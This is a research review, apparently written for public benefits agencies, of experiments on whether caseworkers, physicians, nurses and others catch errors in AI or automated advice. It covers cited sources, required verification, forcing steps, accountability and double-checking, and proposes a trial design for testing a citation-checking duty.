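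Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%, a figure that Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes to the trial and the pilot combined. It appears to come from the trial alone, where average accuracy rose from 49% without suggestions to 70% with them, a relative gain of 44%. Agencies should not read it as the effect of a chatbot with citations in daily use, because the trial had no citations and the pilot's published results cover use and satisfaction but not accuracy.

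Caseworkers in the pilot said they trusted the chatbot more than a broad Google search because every answer showed its sources, according to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025). Some used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. Others preferred to use each program's official website, and some wanted a visible "last updated" date because they were afraid of passing on old rules. Their concern was valid, since a quotation alone can't show that a rule has been superseded.

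One user quoted on Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* page liked not having to leave the chatbot to search for answers. This is a good reason to use an assistant, but it conflicts with a duty to check, which often means looking beyond the displayed quotation. Visible sources could reduce checking if they make people feel that somebody has already done it. The pilot's published results don't include how often caseworkers opened a link, so we can't tell whether this happened.

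### Do officials follow the machine?

Experiments with public officials have produced conflicting answers about automation bias, partly because researchers test for different things.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other information and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as they would if people were especially deferential to machines. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more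 alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits.

This result shows that officials treated the algorithm's advice much like an expert's, but not that they catch its mistakes. A caseworker who accepts wrong answers equally often from a supervisor and a chatbot has no automation bias by this test, but still gives clients wrong answers.

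Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers did not follow AI recommendations blindly, but trusted and followed those that agreed with their own intuitive professional judgment. The researchers see this as promising because experienced officers may correct faulty advice, but discouraging because they may also reject good advice that would have corrected their own biases. Explaining the recommendation had no effect on officers' trust in it.

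This suggests that caseworkers will be least likely to check a wrong answer when they share the AI's mistake. A helper who already believes that anyone can deduct medical mileage will see a "yes" for the 45-year-old as confirmation and have no reason to open the manual. Requiring checks only for answers that seem doubtful would miss this case, while requiring them for every answer would at least make the helper open the manual, although they might still read it looking for agreement.

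A third study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. The participants followed the advice of a discriminatory AI as often as that of an AI designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They weren't public officials, and they assessed applicants rather than statements of policy.

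These findings conflict most clearly over whether people's own knowledge protects them. The police officers relied on their own knowledge, while Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers abandoned theirs even on easy questions. One likely reason is that caseworkers cover a dozen or more programs and are less confident in their knowledge of any one than the police officers were in theirs. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material in the test. In California, people trusted wrong answers too much and right ones too little, which suggests difficulty telling them apart more than a bias toward or against machines. The European professionals seem to have had the same difficulty.

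*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) argues that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people will rely on algorithms too much or too little. It cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. All three conditions are present in benefits work, where the rules are complex and clients are waiting, but a supervisor or auditor may later examine the case. The Dutch experiments alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting how an office in Georgia would behave.

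The evidence people have for judging an answer probably matters more than their general attitude to AI. The law students, who had the evidence in front of them, did slightly better than the AI, while Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers, who had only their memory, did much worse than it. This comparison supports giving caseworkers sources, but the two studies were very different. The students also had a checklist, recent training, and questions with only two possible answers.

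### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring people to check citations. Gosciak and colleagues varied the quality of the suggestions but left out the sources. Worledge and colleagues gave the sources and recommendations together. Magesh and colleagues let adjudicators edit as much or as little as they liked. In the experiments with officials and professionals, participants had no cited rule to look up. Any improvement in these studies could come from the AI's advice, the evidence or people's own care, and compulsory checking might add a lot or nothing.

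To test a checking requirement, a trial would need at least two groups of caseworkers using the same assistant, with the same answers and citations. One group could open the sources if they wished. The other would have to open them and record whether they supported the answer for the client in question. A third group, given the answers without citations, would show how much citations help without the requirement. Some answers would contain deliberate errors, including real quotations that leave out an exception, because testing only invented sources would make checking look far more effective than it is.

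Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose each group had 40 caseworkers, and each caseworker answered 45 questions, nine of which came with a wrong suggestion. Each group would then have 360 chances to catch an error. If the duty to check raised the detection rate from 20% to 40%, the difference would be clear even if similarities among each person's answers halved the effective sample. A smaller effect, such as a rise from 20% to 25%, would need many more people to detect.

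Much of the material for a trial already exists. *SNAP scenarios*, the public release of the question set from the California trial, includes answers that at least two auditors reviewed, and its creators intend it for government agencies as well as researchers. An agency would have to add citations, update the questions for the 2025 law and replace California's options with its own. It would also have to let caseworkers use the manual and record how long they take. If the required check took eight minutes and the office could allow only two, a higher detection rate in the trial would be a poor guide to what would happen with a client on hold.

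## Experiments on how readers use cited sources

Researchers have studied how people use the sources attached to AI answers in settings other than benefits work. A citation can prevent an error only if the reader looks at the source and gives a better final answer because of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a product or answering a medical question. Nearly all of these studies measured whether people relied on the AI's answer, but far fewer measured whether anyone checked it. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at it, because a reader can open the right page and still miss the error.

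### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw links that a search engine had found for the answer, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

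Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could have been chance. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but by 0.27 less if they were random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points could easily be chance, given how widely the ratings varied.

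Each citation appeared as a number, and holding the mouse over it displayed the source's web address. The researchers counted this as a check. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%, half the 20% assumed for optional checking in the worked example. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. The share was 58% among people who saw five citations and 25% among people who saw one. These figures overstate how often people verified a source, because a web address can show that a source is off topic but not what the source says.

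People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, and the experiment can't separate the two. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, citing the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as an answer with no citation, but they didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions. That is discouraging for a benefits office, because a caseworker who finds one irrelevant citation has good reason to check the next few answers more carefully.

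The researchers did not grade the answers, so we don't know how much of the extra trust was deserved.

### How often people look at a source

Other researchers have recorded people's clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing records from March 2025 to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on some Google results pages. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and did not mention the references to them. *The Decision to Verify* used a browser extension to record which websites people visited while answering six quiz questions with a chatbot's help.

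| Study | What counted as looking | How often people looked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Holding the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% of visits to pages with an Overview |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for the chatbot with the highest rate |
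| *The Decision to Verify* | Visiting any website that was not an AI tool | 82 of 199 people on every question, 63 on none |

The Google figure probably understates how often caseworkers would check sources, since a wrong answer to most searches does the user little harm. The students' figure is more worrying because their whole task was to judge accuracy, although the sample was tiny. The students also rated most of the chatbots, including some with poor references, above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

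In the study whose material is closest to benefits manuals, *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 young adults two legislative bills about AI and an assistant whose cited passages were one click away. Some participants said the citations made them trust the answers more, but they rarely opened them. One described the citations as a way to cross-check the answers, but said, "I have not checked the sources here." These findings are based on participants' accounts, not a count of clicks. The researchers suggest putting the cited text next to the statement it supports and having people confirm an important provision before writing their own proposals, but they have not tested this.

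Nava's assistant displays its quotations, so caseworkers can read them without clicking. Low click rates are still a problem because some errors, such as a missing age condition, don't show in the quotation.

### Checking the wrong answers

Occasional checking can still work well if people check the answers most likely to be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot answered half of the questions incorrectly, but whether an answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether participants visited a website. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more. People with high trust were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions.

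People who visited more websites did not give better answers either, partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions on which websites disagree and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the error. A caseworker with an official manual is in a better position, unless the manual is out of date. People who tended to consult a second AI tool scored higher, but they may have been better at such questions anyway.

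The chatbot's answers included links to sources, but these links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer almost always did their own searches. This takes longer than clicking a link, but a caseworker who searches might find a state exception that the assistant did not cite.

Asking the chatbot more questions is a poor substitute for checking its sources. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded the actions of 77 people whose chatbot gave them planted misinformation (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026). Some of those who relied on the chatbot most had hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the false answer.

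### Physicians who had to judge every source

An agency can try to raise low click rates by making the check compulsory. The closest test of this comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, for a total of 736 decisions.

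The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited, which came from clinical guidelines and a textbook. Before they could continue, they had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support the AI's answer. They were instructed to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

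This resembles a strict citation check but is easier than the one most caseworkers would face. Each question had at most five passages, which were already on the screen with relevant sentences highlighted. The researchers withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than the source's reputation. They expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

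The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The average doesn't show how participants treated good and bad advice separately, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures. **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right. **Relative self-reliance** is how often people kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

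Overall, the physicians scored about 64% on both, but their scores differed greatly depending on whether they had judged at least one passage to support the AI's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer (relative AI reliance) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

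When physicians thought a passage supported the advice, they were therefore much more likely to follow right advice but much less likely to reject wrong advice. In 15 of the 23 decisions at the lower left, a physician who had been right gave up the right answer after judging that a source supported the wrong one.

The figures for self-reliance come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

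A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer might have been more likely to rate a passage as supportive and also more likely to switch. A persuasive AI answer could also have influenced both the rating and the switch, since physicians read it before they judged the passages. In either case, the rating would be correlated with switching but would not cause it.

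The study also had no group that saw the AI's answers without citations and no group that could skip the ratings, so the gain of almost 12 points could come from the AI's answers, the passages, the ratings or a second look at the question. Answering first may also have helped. It is one of several methods researchers have tried to make people think before they accept AI advice.

### How many errors the physicians caught

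The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of these, a detection rate of 34% calculated from the published counts. In all 31, the physician had been right from the start and kept that answer. In another 44 of the 92, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of these became right. Judging the sources sometimes helped physicians keep a right answer, but it never led them to one that neither they nor the AI had already given.

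When the AI was right, the physicians still gave a wrong final answer in 67 of 644 decisions, or about 10%. With these rates, the formula for checking gives a break-even AI error rate of about 24%. This AI was wrong 12.5% of the time, so accepting every answer would have made the physicians 87.5% accurate, compared with 82.6% after they judged the sources. The caseworkers in Los Angeles also did worse than their chatbots when the chatbots were about this accurate, and by a larger margin than the physicians.

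The ratings work as a rough test for errors. Physicians found no supportive passage for half of the AI's wrong answers and about 19% of its right ones. An office that sent every answer without a supportive passage to a supervisor would therefore catch half the errors, but only about one in four of the answers it sent would be wrong.

Poor citations for right answers may have reduced the physicians' accuracy more than convincing citations for wrong answers did. In the 50 decisions where the physicians had started wrong and saw no support for the AI's answer, they rejected a right answer 33 times. By comparison, they gave up 15 right answers because a source seemed to support the AI's error. A benefits office might likewise improve average accuracy by finding better quotations for right answers, but that wouldn't protect clients who receive a convincing wrong answer.

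### Evidence that sources reduce overreliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether people saw sources. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

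Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This experiment is better evidence about cause than the physician study because the researchers controlled which answers had sources.

People felt more confident when they saw an explanation, sources or both, and they were less likely to ask a follow-up question. An agency therefore can't use caseworkers' confidence to judge whether citations are helping. According to the research summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), verifying the sources improved people's judgment of when to rely on an answer but did not eliminate overreliance. If people choose whether to verify, some of that improvement may come from differences between those who do and those who don't.

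Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained inconsistencies, meaning statements that can't all be true. In a benefits office, an inconsistent answer might say the medical deduction is for people who are elderly or disabled, then grant it to a healthy 45-year-old. But the inconsistencies arose naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three may explain the result.

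More recent experiments by Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, suggest an even larger benefit. They tested claims about visits to a shopping website, such as the share of customers who abandoned their carts. Each citation linked a claim to the steps and results that produced it. For example, a panel might show that the software selected visitors from one country and then counted how many reached the checkout.

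In each of two experiments, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another saw them with computer code, and a third saw them with the citation panel. All the claims in the first experiment were correct, and citations raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. The second experiment included four wrong claims.

| Average rating in the second experiment | Claims alone | With code | With citations |
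|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Four wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones, while those with citations could clearly tell them apart. But the citation panel marked each error in red, and its markings were always correct, so the result shows that people believe accurate warnings. It does not show that they can find errors by reading a source. The software tested on legal citations missed many errors and raised many false alarms, so a benefits office could not expect warnings this reliable.

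The group with code is a better guide to what people do with unmarked evidence. Their average rating of the wrong claims was close to zero, so the code made them doubtful but did not convince them the claims were wrong. Two of the four errors came from a missing filter, similar to the missing age condition in the medical travel example. For instance, a claim about visitors aged 45 to 70 actually described visitors of all ages. Law and colleagues caution that they measured how accurate the claims seemed, and that someone who recognizes a wrong claim may not know how to correct it.

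### When a source helps and when it misleads

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the physicians resisted wrong advice very well when no passage seemed to support it. Sources probably reduce overreliance when readers can see that they don't match the answer, and increase it when they seem to match. The average effect then depends on how often wrong answers come with convincing sources. About half of the wrong answers in the physician study did, but none did in the second provenance experiment, because every wrong claim had a red mark.

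The type of question also matters. Kim and colleagues' preliminary study included questions that a single sentence on a good page can settle, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. A physician choosing a treatment may read a passage about the right disease and drug that does not establish which option is best for the patient. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians in their study had trouble telling passages that were only on topic from passages that proved the answer. This was easier for the law students who reviewed default judgments, because the quotations usually contained the fact they needed.

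Readers' own knowledge could also explain some of the difference. The physicians were right 71% of the time before they saw the AI, so they had many right answers that they could change to wrong ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, for which a source may be the only evidence a participant has. Caseworkers are somewhere in between. The control group in Los Angeles got 49% of the SNAP questions right, and an experienced eligibility worker would probably do better on familiar rules.

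In benefits work, a source can support a wrong answer. The federal regulation supports the wrong answer of $12.13 for the Georgia driver, so a careful caseworker who had to rate that source could reasonably call it supportive. The physicians may not have had this problem. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported the AI's answer when it was wrong, and that a physician who saw support had therefore misread the evidence.

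A required check would therefore probably work best on real sources that don't support the answer, such as the quotation about the Child Tax Credit under Nava's answer about a different credit. It would probably do little about errors from omitted exceptions, and might add to them by giving the caseworker a reason to abandon a correct belief. It could help to have caseworkers list the conditions in the rule and say how the client meets each one, because they would be more likely to notice a missing age than if they only had to mark the source as supportive. None of these studies tested that version.

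An experiment to test this would have to vary the answers and the sources separately. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, and no evidence at all. In a benefits version, the transportation row would be evidence that only matches the topic of the wrong "yes" to the 45-year-old, and the paragraph limiting the deduction to elderly or disabled people would contradict that answer.

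An agency running this test would need caseworkers to record their own answers before seeing the assistant's, since neither reliance measure can be calculated without those answers. It would also need far more wrong answers than the physician study had, because with 23 decisions in a group, each decision changes the result by more than four percentage points.

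## Experiments that make people check

All the physicians in the dermatology study had to judge every source, so the results can't show what effect the requirement had. Other researchers have compared people who had to check a machine's answer with people who didn't have to, or have varied the timing of the answer and what people had to justify afterwards. The participants included online workers, students, pilots and nurses, but no caseworkers.

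### Thinking before the answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think it through. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Examples include checklists, compulsory pauses, and a requirement to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

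Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to see it.

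The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing steps, people followed the AI on 48% of the pictures it got wrong, instead of 64%. But they still did much worse on those pictures than people who had no AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

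The published averages imply that a forcing step lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the pictures the AI got right. This drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, a forcing step improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. A forcing step would make people slightly less accurate if the AI were wrong 15% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three steps, so their experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. For a helper who can put a client on hold for two minutes, the wait would use a quarter of that time.

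People rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who gave higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse on the pictures the AI got wrong. An office that chooses its assistant by asking staff which design they like could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to catch.

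The researchers also worried that forcing steps mainly help people who enjoy demanding thought. The results depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people and the other participants improved by a similar amount at removing the right ingredient. When they also had to choose the best replacement, those who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11%. The others improved from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance.

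Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgments, and three forcing steps failed to reduce that bias. The paper also cites evidence that showing people an AI's whole solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers more than showing them part of it and having them finish the reasoning themselves.

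One plausible explanation is that thinking harder helps only if people have useful evidence to consider. The meal pictures contained most of the evidence, and people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time. A prediction of violence gives people much less to check. A caseworker who doesn't know that the medical deduction depends on age or disability won't learn it by waiting 30 seconds, so a forcing step for benefits questions would have to make the caseworker consult the manual.

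### Telling people they must verify

A flight-simulator experiment comes closest to testing a duty to check. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, compared people who could verify a machine's instructions with people who had to. The participants, 144 students working alone or in pairs, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press.

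The aid gave a wrong instruction six times and failed to announce an event another six times. Participants knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map, on the same screen, were always right. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against these displays. A second group learned that they had to check every instruction. A third group also had to check every instruction, and learned that people tend to rely on such aids too much, what errors this causes, and how to prevent them.

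| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share of wrong instructions not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 36% |
| Had to verify | 3.31 | 45% |
| Had to verify and learned about common errors | 2.59 | 57% |

Skitka concluded that only the training about errors helped, and that the duty alone had no effect. The second conclusion is too strong. The true effect of the duty could be anything from about 1.4 fewer errors out of six to about 0.4 more, judging by how much scores varied within each group. By the same rough calculation, the gap between the duty alone and the duty with training could be due to chance, although Skitka's own test found it significant.

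Still, students with a duty to verify followed more than half of the wrong instructions, even though checking took only a glance. Showing half of all participants the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did having a second person in the crew.

None of these measures reduced the number of events that people missed because the aid had not announced them, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Omitted exceptions pose a similar problem in benefits work. If an assistant leaves out Georgia's flat deduction, a caseworker who verifies every statement in its answer may still not notice.

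The joystick task competed for the students' attention as a client on the phone would compete for a caseworker's. Caseworkers might be more careful because their decisions affect a client's income, while the students were earning course credit. But a caseworker's check takes minutes instead of a second, and the source may be incomplete. An agency therefore has little reason to expect much from simply telling caseworkers to verify citations.

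### Having to answer for the result

A duty to check may work better if people expect to have to justify what they did. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias* with trained pilots in airline-type cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

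What people are accountable for also seems to matter. In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that automation bias fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A benefits office that mainly tracks call length or cases closed is holding its staff accountable for speed or volume instead.

A small experiment suggests that accountability may help most when an automated aid is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable for their performance.

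Accountability is harder to create in benefits work than in a laboratory, where the experimenter sees every response. State auditors examine only a sample of SNAP cases, long after the eligibility worker has finished them, and nobody may ever review what a helper told a client over the phone. A supervisor who discussed a few checked answers with each worker every week would come closer to these experimental conditions. None of the papers reports how much time accountability takes, so an agency would have to measure that itself.

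Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to make them admit when they don't know an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six questions chosen to be hard for them and to make a language model invent answers. Those who could consult the model were less willing to say they didn't know, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. A caseworker who can't find support for an AI answer may feel similar pressure to accept it. A checking form should therefore include a "could not confirm" option, and someone should be available to handle the answers marked that way.

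### Warnings and training

The simplest intervention is an on-screen warning that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that such general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one trial they cover, Kıyak and colleagues gave some medical students ChatGPT's standard warning, which did not change how the students used its diagnostic advice. In another, Spearing and colleagues found that material about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements that AI had written. In a benefits office, more skepticism of AI in general could just lead caseworkers to override more correct suggestions, since the Los Angeles caseworkers already rejected many.

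Specific warnings look more useful. Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that this helped people verify errors and decide when to rely on the AI in all three kinds of task tested. Skitka's most successful training was also specific, explaining two kinds of error and how to prevent each. An agency might similarly tell benefits caseworkers that the assistant is reliable on federal thresholds but often leaves out state options.

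Reading such a note takes a few seconds, but to write one the agency would have to audit the assistant's answers, and repeat the audit whenever the vendor changed the model. An outdated warning could direct attention to errors the assistant no longer makes. Even so, writing these notes seems a better use of limited staff time than telling caseworkers to be careful with everything, partly because the notes give them a reason to spend longer on some answers than on others.

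### Arguments for both answers

People who have read an answer tend to notice evidence that supports it, a form of confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing the opposing case helps. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model that had been right on three of the four, and gave a final answer. Half of them first read the model's best argument for each side.

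Participants were right 55% of the time before using the model. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. The process took about seven minutes per question.

A benefits assistant could similarly tell a caseworker that the 45-year-old can deduct mileage, then give the strongest case that this client can't. A good opposing argument would probably mention the age and disability condition, which the quoted row leaves out. Reading a short paragraph takes much less time than searching the manual. But nobody appears to have tested this approach with caseworkers, and weak objections to right answers might lead caseworkers to override them.

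The same researchers' second experiment raises more doubt about citation checks. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same subjects. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens as proof. They could not use other AI tools. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

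This was a stricter check than any benefits office is likely to impose, yet it produced no gain over accepting the AI's answers.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of points to investigate | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI answer | 73% |

Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one claim made people more confident in the whole answer. Similarly, a caseworker might find "mileage" in Georgia's chart and stop reading. The lists of points did not help, perhaps because only about 40% of the suggestions were, in experts' judgment, likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

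Bonuses did not clearly solve the problem. A later group of freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each right answer, almost doubling their pay, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose. In the first experiment, telling people about a bonus had no significant effect either, though the incentive was strange because the bonus depended on whether the same model became more accurate by imitating how they questioned it.

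Caseworkers should do somewhat better than the freelancers because they know the subject and have an official manual, while the freelancers searched the open web for answers in specialist fields. The experiment resembles casework more closely when a question depends on several rules than when a caseworker can answer it from a single page.

### The second nurse

Hospitals have used compulsory checks for decades. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result, and then they compare. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether five milliliters is right.

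The difference matters because a second check helps only with errors that the first one missed. If each nurse misses a third of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a third of a third, or about 11%. If the second nurse tends to accept the first one's conclusions, the pair could miss almost as many errors as one nurse working alone.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and concluded that the evidence for it was insufficient. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. Across the 13 studies, nurses followed the policy for 52% to 97% of doses. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, and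 none examined whether patients suffered less harm.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) report the most detailed observations. They followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these.

| Check, where the hospital required one | Doses | Share |
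|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses did the part of the double-check that was easy to record, but they almost never checked independently. Double-checked doses had slightly fewer errors than other doses, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

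This doesn't prove that the checks were useless. Nurses complied so often that few unchecked doses were left for comparison, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The 36 independent checks are too few to judge. But the benefit is less clear than a hospital would hope for from a safeguard that takes this much time.

Optional checks had better results. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may pay more attention to a check they have decided to make. But more careful nurses may have chosen to check more often, or nurses may have checked more when the ward was quiet, so this result doesn't show that voluntary checking works better.

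### How a required check becomes a primed one

Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards that required two nurses to sign for each medicine, describes their checks as "performative at best". Staff lacked the time and people for independent checks, and some saw no point in repeating them for familiar medicines. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

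*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse made proper checks less likely. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems that record each check seemed to increase compliance, but the evaluations were limited. A record of a check also doesn't prove that the second person thought independently. Benefits offices have many of the same problems, and an eligibility worker who sees the same income question ten times a day has a similar reason to assume the answer hasn't changed.

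The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, objects to drawing broad conclusions from Koyama and colleagues' review. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, it accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The objection is fair because most of the evidence concerns checks that were primed or that researchers never classified.

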